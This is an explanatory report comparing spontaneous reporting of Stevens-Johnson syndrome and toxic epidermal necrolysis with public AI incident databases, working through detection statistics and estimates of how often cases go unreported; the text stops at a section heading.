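# Reporting Rare Severe Skin Reactions to Drugs as a Precedent for Detecting Rare Serious Harms from AI Systems

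## Severe skin reactions, spontaneous reports and AI incident records

Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis (SJS/TEN) are two grades of severity of one rare disease in which the outer layer of the skin dies and comes away, usually because of a drug. It affects roughly one to two people per million each year. Doctors and regulators tend to learn that a new drug can cause SJS/TEN only after the drug has reached the market, and largely through spontaneous reports. These are unsolicited accounts of a suspected harm that doctors, patients and companies send to a regulator or a manufacturer. Pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines in use, relies on such reports.

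Artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach the public somewhat as drugs do. Developers test them before release, but some harms come to light only in use. Several organisations now keep public records of such harms, and a small literature since 2021 presents pharmacovigilance as a model for handling them. How well that model would work for harms as rare as SJS/TEN depends on details of both reporting systems, beginning with what each counts.

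### The disease and how often it occurs

Doctors grade the disease by how much of the body surface has lost its epidermis, the outermost layer of skin. Under 10% is SJS, over 30% is TEN, and anything between is an intermediate or overlap form. *Epidemiology of cutaneous adverse drug reactions* (Mockenhaupt, 2017) treats the grades as a single disease with the same cause and mechanism, a mass self-destruction of skin cells. In Mockenhaupt's figures, 9% of patients with SJS die within six weeks of onset, compared with 29% of those with the intermediate form and 48% of those with TEN. The overall figure is 25%.

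TEN begins like influenza, with fever, aches and malaise lasting from a day to two weeks. *Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis* (Canhão, Pinheiro and Cabral, 2022) describes the painful, dark-centred spots that then appear on the face and trunk and merge into blisters within days. After that, the epidermis detaches, sometimes from nearly the whole body in under 24 hours. More than nine in ten patients also have raw sores in the mouth, eyes, genitals or other moist linings, usually a day or more before the skin detaches. The condition resembles a severe burn, and burn units are the preferred place to treat it. Infection causes more than half of the deaths. Nearly all survivors have lasting damage, most often scars or changes in pigment, and eye injuries can cause blindness.

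The main causes are ordinary medicines. They include antibacterial sulfonamides (above all co-trimoxazole), the gout drug allopurinol, the epilepsy drugs carbamazepine, phenytoin, phenobarbital and lamotrigine, the HIV drug nevirapine, and the oxicam group of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Canhão and colleagues attribute 80 to 85% of TEN cases to drugs and count over 220 drugs with some link to it.

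Timing helps narrow down which drug caused a reaction. Among patients who had taken one of the strongly associated drugs, Mockenhaupt found that 85 to 100% had started it less than eight weeks before the reaction. The median time from starting the drug to the reaction was 15 days for carbamazepine, 20 for allopurinol and 24 for phenytoin. A doctor with a new case can therefore concentrate on drugs the patient started in the past two months.

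The best incidence figures come from Germany, where a registry has tried since 1990 to record every hospitalised case of SJS/TEN. About 1,700 hospitals take part. Each quarter the registry sends their departments a reminder with a reply postcard, and it telephones departments that have not replied for a long time. Dermatologists then judge whether each case is genuine, without knowing which drugs the patient took. Over about 20 years, the registry has found between 1.53 and 1.89 cases per million inhabitants per year. Published figures from other countries range from 1.4 to 6. Mockenhaupt attributes this spread to small populations, differing diagnostic criteria and uneven coding in automated medical databases.

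Specialists had to agree on a definition before any of this counting was possible. For decades doctors equated SJS with erythema multiforme majus, a similar-looking condition that infections cause far more often than drugs do, so they misjudged the causes of SJS.

"One to two per million" is the number of cases per million inhabitants per year, including inhabitants who took no medicine. In a country of 80 million, it means 80 to 160 cases a year from all causes. It is not the risk to a person who takes a given drug. Suppose that 100,000 of those 80 million people start a new medicine and ten of them develop SJS/TEN. The medicine has added 0.125 cases per million inhabitants, a change well within the range over which the German figure has moved, yet the risk to its users is one in 10,000. Calculating that risk for a real drug requires a count of the people who took it, which national incidence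 figures do not supply. Some groups are also at much higher risk than the average. For people with HIV, Canhão and colleagues give an incidence of TEN of about one per thousand per year.

### One report, from bedside to database

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that trials before approval generally enrol no more than about 3,000 people. The first cases of a rare skin reaction to a new drug will therefore probably appear in ordinary hospitals. Suppose a man of 60 starts a newly approved gout drug. Three weeks later he is in hospital with a fever, a raw mouth and skin loss over a fifth of his body. The dermatologist suspects the drug, stops it and fills in a report form.

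Regulators accept the form as a valid report only if it includes an identifiable patient, an adverse event, a suspected product and an identifiable reporter. An age or a sex, without a name, is enough to establish that the patient exists. The dermatologist only has to suspect the product, not prove that it caused the reaction. A useful report includes much more than this minimum. Balendran and colleagues list the dose, the treatment dates, the batch number, the reason for prescribing, the other drugs the patient was taking, and how the reaction was managed and ended.

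Staff at the regulator or the company then code the case by translating the doctor's words into a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that "Lyell's syndrome" in one letter and "toxic epidermal necrolysis" in another are recorded under the same term. The record follows E2B, an international template shared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators. Once the case is in the database, reviewers check whether it duplicates a report from another source, read it, and compare it with other reports on the same drug. They are looking for a signal, meaning evidence of a possible new link between the drug and a reaction that is strong enough to justify investigation. If the investigation supports the link, the regulator may change the drug's label or take the drug off the market.

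The dermatologist's report may end up in several databases. The United Kingdom collects reports from professionals and patients through its Yellow Card scheme. In the European Union, national regulators and drug companies submit reports to EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) maintains. Member countries of the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme forward their reports to VigiBase, a global database that dates from 1968. It held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to its resource profile, *VigiBase*.

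On 11 March 2026 (the date given by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, 2026), the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for drugs and separate systems for vaccines, devices, foods and other products. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted that it was unclear how anyone would check the credibility of reports at that speed.

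These totals are not counts of injured patients. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* lists more than 31.2 million reports in that database on nearly 17.9 million separate cases, since one case can produce several reports. In some cases the drug will not have caused the reaction, and an unknown number of real reactions never reach a database. Still, the underlying unit is clearly one patient with one reaction and one or more suspected drugs.

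### The AI incident databases

Unlike databases of spontaneous drug reports, the two main public databases of AI harms are organized by incident. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use caused, or allegedly caused, harm. Both databases find incidents mostly in the news.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, was inspired by records of transport accidents and computer failures. Anyone may submit an event. Editors attach the source documents, which they call reports, to a numbered entry for the event, so ten articles about one robotaxi crash should give ten reports and one incident. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without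 the AI system. They also stress that the entries are publicly documented allegations, which the editors do not independently adjudicate.

The "publicly documented" requirement excludes private reports. The dermatologist's form goes privately to a regulator and counts as soon as it arrives, but a comparable account of harm from a chatbot could not become an entry until it had appeared in a newspaper, a court filing or at least a social media post.

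The database's contents also depend heavily on who is looking for incidents. On its leaderboard, lead editor Daniel Atherton has 902 new incidents and the next named contributor has 93. At least fifteen of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. The roundup warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and they seem clearly unsuitable for that purpose.

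The other database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups about 150,000 news articles a day into events, and language models then sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm but have not) and irrelevant stories. The software collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage will probably appear as a separate event. The OECD is still developing a channel for direct submissions.

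The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. One entry from that week covers the seizure of twelve deepfake pornography sites with about 1,200 victims. Another covers a warning by China's minister of state security about foreign uses of AI, with no victims. Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary in how many people they cover. One covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers one person's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Dividing the number of entries by the number of users would therefore not give the risk to a user, even if the number of users were known.

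### The origin of the analogy

Peter Embí, a physician and medical informatics specialist, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" while heading the Regenstrief Institute, a research institute in Indianapolis. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, Embí recalls first using it at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, during a discussion of how health systems would handle the unintended effects of machine learning. A commentary in JAMA Network Open followed in 2021. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) gives Embí's definition of the term as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Embí (2024) described the idea to a US federal advisory committee as "akin to pharmacovigilance".

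In the 2021 commentary, a response to a study of algorithms that predict postpartum depression, Embí worried mainly about bias and argued that an algorithm's performance shifts when the data, the setting or the users change. Bias differs from a one-in-a-million injury because an algorithm that underrates the risk for one group of patients repeats the same mistake, and routine performance statistics can expose it. But Embí also made an argument that applies to SJS/TEN: even a late-stage trial with thousands of participants is small compared with the population that will eventually use the product, so some adverse events appear only after the trial.

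In 2024, Balendran and colleagues took five practices from drug safety and proposed an AI version of each. Evaluation would continue after approval, at new sites and on new data. Patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers could all file case reports of an "adverse AI-system reaction", giving the software version, the hardware and the events leading up to the error. Hospitals would adopt a common vocabulary, like MedDRA for drugs. To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors sometimes stop it or give it again and watch what happens; for AI, investigators would try to reproduce the error and would remove components of the system one at a time to find the one responsible. Each system would also come with a leaflet listing known adverse events by seriousness and frequency.

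The leaflet exposes a gap in the programme, whose five practices don't include a way to count use. European drug labels call a reaction "very rare" when it affects fewer than one in 10,000 patients, and nobody can use that term without knowing how many people used the product. The omission may be minor for a hospital algorithm, since the hospital can look up how often it ran the software. It is serious outside hospitals, where Balendran and colleagues believe their ideas also apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends adverse event reporting for AI in general, with reports from developers and from the organisations and people who use their systems.

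### Denominators, attribution and reporter incentives

Whether any of this could catch an AI harm as rare as SJS/TEN depends on three comparisons with the drug system. One concerns the denominator, the amount of use among which the harms occurred. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that a raw incident count reflects the true rate of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and people's readiness to notice and report harm, so a rise in the count alone doesn't show which of these has changed. Spontaneous drug reports have the same problem, but drug regulators can look for the amount of use in other sources, such as prescription records. Abraham and colleagues found comparable data for self-driving cars in California, where companies must disclose collisions and the state has records of the miles driven, whereas a chatbot's usage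 figures are held by its provider.

Attribution, or deciding whether the product caused the harm, is relatively easy for SJS/TEN because the disease looks like little else, follows a new prescription within weeks and seldom occurs without a drug. Suicide, fraud and car crashes were all common before AI, so a single case is much weaker evidence that the AI system involved caused the harm. An AI system may also change while keeping its name, whereas allopurinol is the same molecule every year. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026.

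Reporters' incentives determine which harms are recorded. A dermatologist who sees a severe skin reaction did not make the drug, can examine the patient and knows where to send the form, yet many such cases go unreported. A person harmed by a chatbot may see no professional whose job includes reporting the harm. The provider has the conversation logs but may fear a lawsuit, and laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents are recent. Journalists therefore do much of the reporting, and they have their own reasons for choosing a story. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and to miss harms that happen inside private organisations or during routine administration.

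## How many reports it takes to detect a one-in-a-million harm

Three or four reports can be enough to make regulators investigate a drug for SJS/TEN, because a drug's users so rarely develop the disease by coincidence. The same rarity keeps the reaction from appearing in trials before approval, and sometimes keeps it out of the reporting system until millions of people have taken the drug. Fairly simple probability calculations can quantify both effects.

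### What a trial with no cases can rule out

Suppose a company tests a drug on 3,000 people, about the most that trials before approval generally enrol, and none of them develops SJS/TEN. The true risk may still be well above zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance that none of n people develops the condition is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. For more than about 30 people, the answer is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 people, it is one in 1,000.

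*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. In the published series that Eypasch checked, no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 120 in 1,000, depending on the size of the series.

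The rule also gives the number of people a company must treat to see a case. Beasley and Tamura explain in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards* that if a reaction affects one user in 1,000, a company must treat 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At one in 10,000 the company would need 30,000 people, and at one in a million about 3 million. A trial of 3,000 people has only a 0.3% chance of including a case of a one-in-a-million reaction.

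Even a trial that does include a case may not show that the drug caused it. Beasley and Tamura consider a drug that harms one user in 1,000 in a way that never happens to anyone else. A trial would need about 9,700 people on the drug and as many on a placebo to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They then suppose that 0.5% of people would have had the same problem without the drug, and that the drug raises this to 0.6%. The drug still harms one user in 1,000, but by the same method the trial now needs nearly 88,000 people in each group.

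### Counting coincidences

Once a drug is on sale, there is no placebo group. If four users develop SJS/TEN, a reviewer has to estimate how many would have done so anyway, perhaps because of an antibiotic they were also taking. Bégaud (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, proposed calculating this from the background risk of the disease, the number of patients treated and the proportion of cases that reach the reporting system. The background risk has to cover the period in which the drug could plausibly have caused the disease. Mahaux, Bauchau and Van Holle, in *Pharmacoepidemiological considerations in observed-to-expected analyses for vaccines*, treat that period, the risk window, as a separate quantity. Written out in full, the formula is:

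expected coincidental reports = users × background rate × length of the risk window × reporting fraction

Suppose that one million people start a new drug, and that doctors would suspect the drug in any case of SJS/TEN that begins within four weeks. Assume for now that they report every such case. If the background rate is about 1.5 cases per million people per year, close to the German registry's figure, we would expect 1.5 × 4/52, or about 0.115, cases by coincidence. That is roughly one case for every nine such drugs.

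Two or three coincidental cases can still occur when the average is 0.115. For rare, independent events that average λ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events as λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. In the example, the chance of no coincidental case is 89%, of exactly one 10%, and of two or more 0.6%.

Two reports would therefore be suspicious if regulators were watching only this drug, but they watch thousands. Among 1,000 harmless drugs with a million users each, about six would have two or more cases by chance. The chance of three or more is only 0.02% per drug, so a regulator who waited for a third case would usually have no false alarms among the 1,000. Statistical screening of report databases often uses a similar minimum. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a study of heart-rhythm problems in the FDA's reports, lists at least three cases among the conventional criteria.

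Bégaud found that in most situations after a drug's launch, coincidence could plausibly explain no more than one to three reports. Bégaud regarded more than three reports of TEN or agranulocytosis (a severe loss of infection-fighting white blood cells) as a strong warning that requires further investigation. In the example, even if doctors reported every case, about 12 million people would have to take the drug before there was a 5% chance of four coincidental reports.

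### The chance of missing a real reaction

Now suppose that the drug does cause SJS/TEN and multiplies the risk during those four weeks by 20. The million users will have 2.3 cases on average, nearly all of them due to the drug. If one case in ten reaches the regulator, the expected number of reports is 0.23, and the chance of receiving at least one is 21%. With ten million users, the regulator can expect 2.3 reports, and the chance of three or more is about 41%.

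| Users | Effect of the drug | Share of cases reported | Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | all | 0.115 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | risk × 20 | all | 2.3 | 90% | 41% |
| 1 million | risk × 20 | one in ten | 0.23 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 10 million | none | one in ten | 0.115 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 10 million | risk × 20 | one in ten | 2.3 | 90% | 41% |

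A drug that multiplies the risk of a deadly disease twentyfold could reach ten million people and still, more often than not, produce fewer than three reports. Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, calculated the chance of receiving at least one report and the chance of being able to conclude that the link was more than coincidence. They varied the reporting rate, the background incidence, the number of patients and the relative risk, which is the factor by which the drug multiplies the background rate. Both chances were generally low. They concluded that when spontaneous reports do reveal a new risk, the drug and the event are probably strongly associated.

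A drug that causes SJS/TEN more often is much easier to detect. If one user in 10,000 develops SJS/TEN, the drug has multiplied the four-week risk by nearly 900. A million users would have about 100 cases, and if one case in ten is reported, that would produce about ten reports. The chance of at least three reports would be 99.7%.

The one-in-ten reporting fraction used here is an assumption. Roux, Thiessard and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Reporting System Modelling for Data Mining Methods Evaluation in Pharmacovigilance*, treat 10% as the maximum in a simulation of the French reporting system. On the advice of experts, they have doctors report a larger fraction of events when the event is serious, the drug is new or few people know of the link. Their simulated events had background rates of one in 10,000 or one in 50,000, so even the rarer ones were more than ten times as common as SJS/TEN.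 Yet for drugs one year after launch, in the group with fewer users, the median number of reports for a given drug and event was one.

An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. The rule of three can show how weak if the number of people in the trial is replaced with the number of users multiplied by the reporting fraction. At a reporting fraction of 10%, no reports from a million users is no stronger evidence than no cases among 100,000 closely watched patients. It puts an upper limit on the risk of about 30 per million, which is 13 times the risk in the example. Even that limit is uncertain, because nobody knows the true reporting fraction for a new drug.

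### Which harms a few reports can reveal

SJS/TEN suits this method unusually well because its background rate is tiny and some drugs multiply that rate many times over. The short delay between taking the drug and the reaction also helps, because it keeps the risk window small. If a drug could cause the disease at any time in the ten years after treatment, a reviewer would expect 15 coincidental cases per million users instead of 0.115, and two extra cases would not stand out.

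A rare harm is also easier to detect when its symptoms are distinctive. *Numbers of spontaneous reports* (Kant, van Hunsel and van Puijenbroek, 2022) gives an example from vaccine safety. By mid-2021 the Dutch reporting centre Lareb had received more than 100,000 reports of health problems after COVID-19 vaccination. Among the problems reported across Europe was a rare combination of blood clots and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Clinicians linked it to the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines after reading individual cases, in some countries only a few. The paper attributes this to the very specific combination of symptoms.

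Arnaud, Bégaud and colleagues (2017) see the same pattern across drug safety in *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare databases*. They think spontaneous reporting works well for rare and acute reactions such as blistering skin eruptions, agranulocytosis and liver damage, but poorly for events that do not make a doctor think of a drug, such as the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib. Rofecoxib was a selective COX-2 inhibitor. The FDA did receive reports of SJS/TEN in users of drugs from that class, and *Comparison of reporting of Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis* reviews them.

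Heart attacks are hard to detect this way partly because they are so common. Suppose 2,000 people per million have one each year. In the same four weeks, the million users of the new drug would have about 154 heart attacks by coincidence, and that number would often vary by 12 or more by chance. If the drug caused two extra heart attacks, the same as the number of extra SJS/TEN cases in the example, nobody could detect them. If it raised the risk by 20%, it would cause about 31 extra heart attacks, 14 times the number of extra cases in the skin example. But with one case in ten reported, the regulator would receive about 18 reports instead of 15, which is well within the normal variation. Probably even fewer cases would be reported, since few doctors would blame the drug.

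AI harms also differ in their background rates. When an automated moderation system bans a user by mistake, the background rate is zero because the harm could not have happened without the system. One confirmed report is therefore enough to prove that it happens, although not how often. Suicides among chatbot users are closer to the heart attack case, since many would occur among users of a widely used chatbot even if it caused none. Applying the formula to a chatbot would also require the number of users and a risk window. Doctors have measured the delay between taking a drug and developing SJS/TEN, but there is no comparable figure for how long after a conversation a harm should still count.

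### Errors in the inputs

The calculation depends on the background rate, which is often uncertain. Mahaux and colleagues note that published estimates for some events differ by a factor of ten. *医薬品・医療機器等安全性情報 No.290* (2012), a safety bulletin from Japan's health ministry (MHLW), gives one to six cases of SJS and 0.4 to 1.2 cases of TEN per million people per year. Adding the two upper figures gives 7.2, almost five times the rate in the example. The expected number of coincidental cases among the million users would then rise from 0.115 to 0.55, and the chance of two or more would rise from 0.6% to about 11%. The chance of four or more would still be only about 0.25%, so Bégaud's threshold still works well at this higher rate.

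It is less reliable if the drug's users are unlike the general population. At Canhão and colleagues' rate for TEN among people with HIV, about one per thousand per year, 10,000 people starting a new HIV drug would have 0.77 coincidental cases in four weeks, over six times as many as a million ordinary users. The comparison would also be misleading if the reported cases and the background rate used different definitions of TEN. The Japanese bulletin describes TEN as skin loss over more than 10% of the body, whereas Mockenhaupt sets the threshold at 30%.

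Under-reporting makes a real reaction harder to find, but it also reduces the number of coincidental reports, so each report is stronger evidence. Suppose regulators have three reports from ten million users. If doctors report every case, the chance of three or more coincidental reports is about 11%, so the reports prove little. If doctors report one case in ten, the chance is 0.02%. For this reason, Kant and colleagues regard a signal as supported even when the number of reports is only close to the number of coincidental cases expected with complete reporting.

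Mahaux and colleagues suggest showing the result for every plausible combination of background rate and reporting fraction, so that outside reviewers can apply their own assumptions. In their invented example, the same reports could support opposite conclusions depending on those assumptions. The reported cases exceeded the number expected by coincidence unless doctors had reported more than 95% of all cases under the lowest of three published background rates, or more than 18% under the highest.

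Publicity can change the reporting fraction while reports are still arriving. After news coverage of a suspected reaction, doctors look for it and report cases they would previously have ignored. If the fraction rose from 10% to 100%, the ten million users of a harmless drug would produce 1.15 coincidental reports instead of 0.115. Some doctors may also start diagnosing the reaction in patients with similar symptoms, and Mahaux and colleagues warn that reports can then outnumber real cases. Publicity also violates the Poisson assumption that reports are independent, because one report leads to others. The early reports, from doctors who did not know of each other's cases, are therefore usually the most informative. The problem is greater for AI incident databases, which learn of most cases through publicity.

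Duplicate reports matter more for rare harms than for common ones, since three reports about the same patient would meet a threshold of three. Mahaux and colleagues point out that reviewers often lack the details they need to recognise duplicates.

Even a correct calculation accounts only for coincidence, not for the chance that a doctor misdiagnosed the disease or blamed the wrong one of several drugs. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 47 first reports of suspected reactions and judged 35 clearly correct. Nineteen of the 47 had lacked good supporting evidence at the time, and later work had verified only seven of those. Of the other 12, seven concerned blood disorders, the group that includes agranulocytosis. Some of the 12 may have been real reactions that were too rare to confirm. Still, a first report is clearly weaker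 evidence than the four or more reports Bégaud had in mind.

Experience during the COVID-19 pandemic has made specialists more cautious about using such calculations to find new harms. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) reviewed vaccine companies' experience and found that low confidence in the assumptions made the calculations less useful for detecting signals, although they remained useful for examining signals already raised. *Observed Versus Expected Analysis* (2025) suggests that a carefully targeted comparison within the report database could replace the automated version of the method, because the number of people exposed, the background rate and the risk window may all be inaccurate for a newly suspected harm. Kant and colleagues would not rely on either kind of statistic without also reading the cases closely.

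## How many severe skin reactions go unreported, and why

Some direct evidence from TEN supports the assumption that regulators hear of one case in ten. In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004) compared reports of TEN in Canada's national programme with the cases Canadian hospitals had treated, and calculated two reporting fractions, 10% and 4%. Both calculations have serious flaws, but other evidence suggests that 10% is about right.

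### The Canadian study

The reporting programme held 25 reports of TEN for 1995 to 2000, including six deaths. Mittmann and colleagues also contacted all 22 burn centres in Canada. Fourteen replied, and twelve of those had admitted a total of 250 patients with TEN. National hospital discharge records suggested about 674 cases. The 25 reports equal 10% of the burn centres' count and 4% of the estimate from discharge records.

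The 10% figure is correct only if all 25 reports were about the 250 burn patients. Two investigators compared the records by age, sex, place, outcome and date, and found only three possible matches. On that evidence, doctors had reported 1.2% of the burn patients, and the other 22 reports were about people treated elsewhere. The matching may have been poor, since 32% of the reports gave no location. Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those missing from both. That method gives 25 × 250 / 3, or about 2,080 cases, which would be 11 per million people per year. This is far above published rates for TEN, so either the investigators missed matches or the burn centres and the reporting doctors tended to see different patients.

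The 4% figure has a different problem. Hospitals recorded TEN, SJS and erythema multiforme under a single code, and 4,349 discharges carried it. To estimate how many of these were TEN, Mittmann and colleagues went back to the reporting programme, which had 161 reports of the three conditions. TEN accounted for 25 of the 161, or 15.5%, and 15.5% of 4,349 is 674. Written out, the reporting fraction is:

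25 / (4,349 × 25/161) = 161 / 4,349 = 3.7%

The number of TEN cases cancels out, so the result is the reporting fraction for all three conditions together, including many cases of erythema multiforme that infections caused and doctors had no reason to report. If doctors report TEN more readily than the milder conditions, the true fraction for TEN is higher than 4%.

Each source also implies a yearly incidence, given Canada's population of about 30.75 million at the time.

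| Source | TEN cases in six years | Cases per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting programme | 25 | 0.14 |
| Reports and burn centres, less the three possible matches | 272 | 1.5 |
| Estimate from hospital discharges | 674 | 3.7 |

*Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting* also gives an incidence of at least one per 100,000, which is nearly seven times the rate that 272 cases imply. Someone probably divided six years of cases by the population without also dividing by six.

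A nationwide study of Korean insurance claims, *Incidence of Stevens-Johnson Syndrome and Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis*, found 0.94 to 1.45 cases of TEN per million people per year. At those rates, Canada would have had between 173 and 268 cases in the six years, and 25 reports would be 9 to 14% of them. This supports the one-in-ten figure better than either of the original calculations, although it assumes that TEN is about as common in Canada as in Korea. The burn centres' count could be too low, because eight centres did not reply and some patients were probably on ordinary wards. It could also be too high, because some centres supplied only the mixed code, so their lists may include milder disease.

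### Estimates from elsewhere

Most measurements of the reporting fraction concern drug reactions other than severe skin reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with a more intensive search for cases. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

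Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In hospitals, where patients with SJS/TEN are usually treated, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. Nineteen studies looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, as a study of SJS/TEN would, and their median was 85%. This means a median of 15% were reported, which is close to the range that the Korean rates imply for Canada.

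British figures from the early 1990s allow the same calculation as the Canadian discharge records. In a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 June 1996 vol 280 cc148-9W*, 1996), a health minister reported 4,494 hospital episodes of erythema multiforme, SJS and TEN in England over five years. The Yellow Card scheme received 813 reports of these conditions in roughly the same period, which is 18% of the number of episodes and almost five times the Canadian ratio. The minister warned against comparing the two numbers directly, because one patient may account for several hospital episodes and drugs do not cause every case. The Yellow Card scheme also covers the whole United Kingdom, while the hospital figures cover only England.

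*Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) shows how misleading the ratio of reports to hospital cases can be. Across 20 types of reaction, the ratio of British reports to hospital cases ranged from 0 to 130%, and from 7 to 168% for fatal cases. A ratio above 100% means there were more reports than hospital cases, so the two sources must have covered partly different patients.

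*Stevens–Johnson Syndrome and Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis*, a more recent analysis of the Russian national database, found 170 reports of SJS/TEN between April 2019 and December 2023. In a country of about 146 million people, that is 0.25 reports per million per year. If SJS/TEN were as common in Russia as the lowest German figure, 1.53 per million, 16% of cases would have been reported. The share would be 9% at the French rate of 2.6 per million in HealthDay's *Incidence of Epidermal Necrolysis 2.6 Cases Per Million Person-Years* (2024), and 4% at the highest Korean rate for SJS and TEN combined. Two thirds of the Russian reports were of TEN, but only a fifth of the Korean patients had it, so Russian doctors probably report the most severe cases much more often than the milder ones.

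Some Australian reporting rates are far higher, but they measure referrals within a hospital. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, one hospital had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Goldblatt, Khumra and colleagues (2017), in *Poor reporting and documentation in drug-associated Steven Johnson Syndrome*, cite what appears to be the same study and describe these reports as referrals to the hospital's own drug reaction committee, which may not reach the national regulator. Of the 26 SJS/TEN cases that Goldblatt and colleagues examined at a Melbourne hospital, only half had been referred to such a committee. The discharge summary named every suspected drug in 58% of cases, and the family doctor's record did so in 27%. After leaving hospital, two patients received the suspected antibiotic or a related one again, apparently without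 harm.

All of these estimates need a second count of the same disease. Hospitals supply it because they record a diagnosis of TEN whether or not anyone blames a drug. Hospitals and police do not routinely record whether a chatbot was involved in a suicide or a fraud, so researchers cannot yet estimate what share of the cases involving chatbots the AI incident databases contain.

### Why clinicians do not report

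In 1976 William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, proposed a list of reasons for not reporting that became known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers added to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version to sort the reasons in 65 studies from 36 countries. The most relevant ones were:

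| Reason | What it means | Share of studies mentioning it | Average share of respondents giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that serious reactions are already known when a drug goes on sale | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
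| Insecurity | Thinking it nearly impossible to tell which drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Not having a report form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of liability | Worry about involvement in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |

The first column of percentages shows the share of studies in which each reason came up, not the share of clinicians who gave it. Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies, but on average only 38% of respondents gave it as a reason.

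Some of these reasons apply to SJS/TEN better than others. One common form of ignorance, the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, should not stop anyone from reporting a disease that kills a quarter of its patients. Complacency matters more, because a trial of 3,000 people will almost certainly miss a reaction this rare. Insecurity is understandable when a patient has taken several drugs, although a valid report requires only a suspicion. The 11 Melbourne cases that Goldblatt and colleagues linked to antibiotics involved 17 suspect antibiotics.

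Indifference to reporting is a serious mistake when a drug is new, since three or four reports may be enough to start an investigation. It is easier to defend when the drug is old. The regulator learns very little from another case of TEN after carbamazepine, and a busy dermatologist may reasonably put other work ahead of filling in the form. The report doesn't help the patient being treated, and the dermatologist may never learn whether it helped anyone else.

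These surveys are weak evidence of what would make clinicians report. A doctor who blames lack of time might still not report if given more time. Only three of the 65 studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not, and none described the people who did not respond. Two took place where no reporting system yet existed.

### Drug companies and patients

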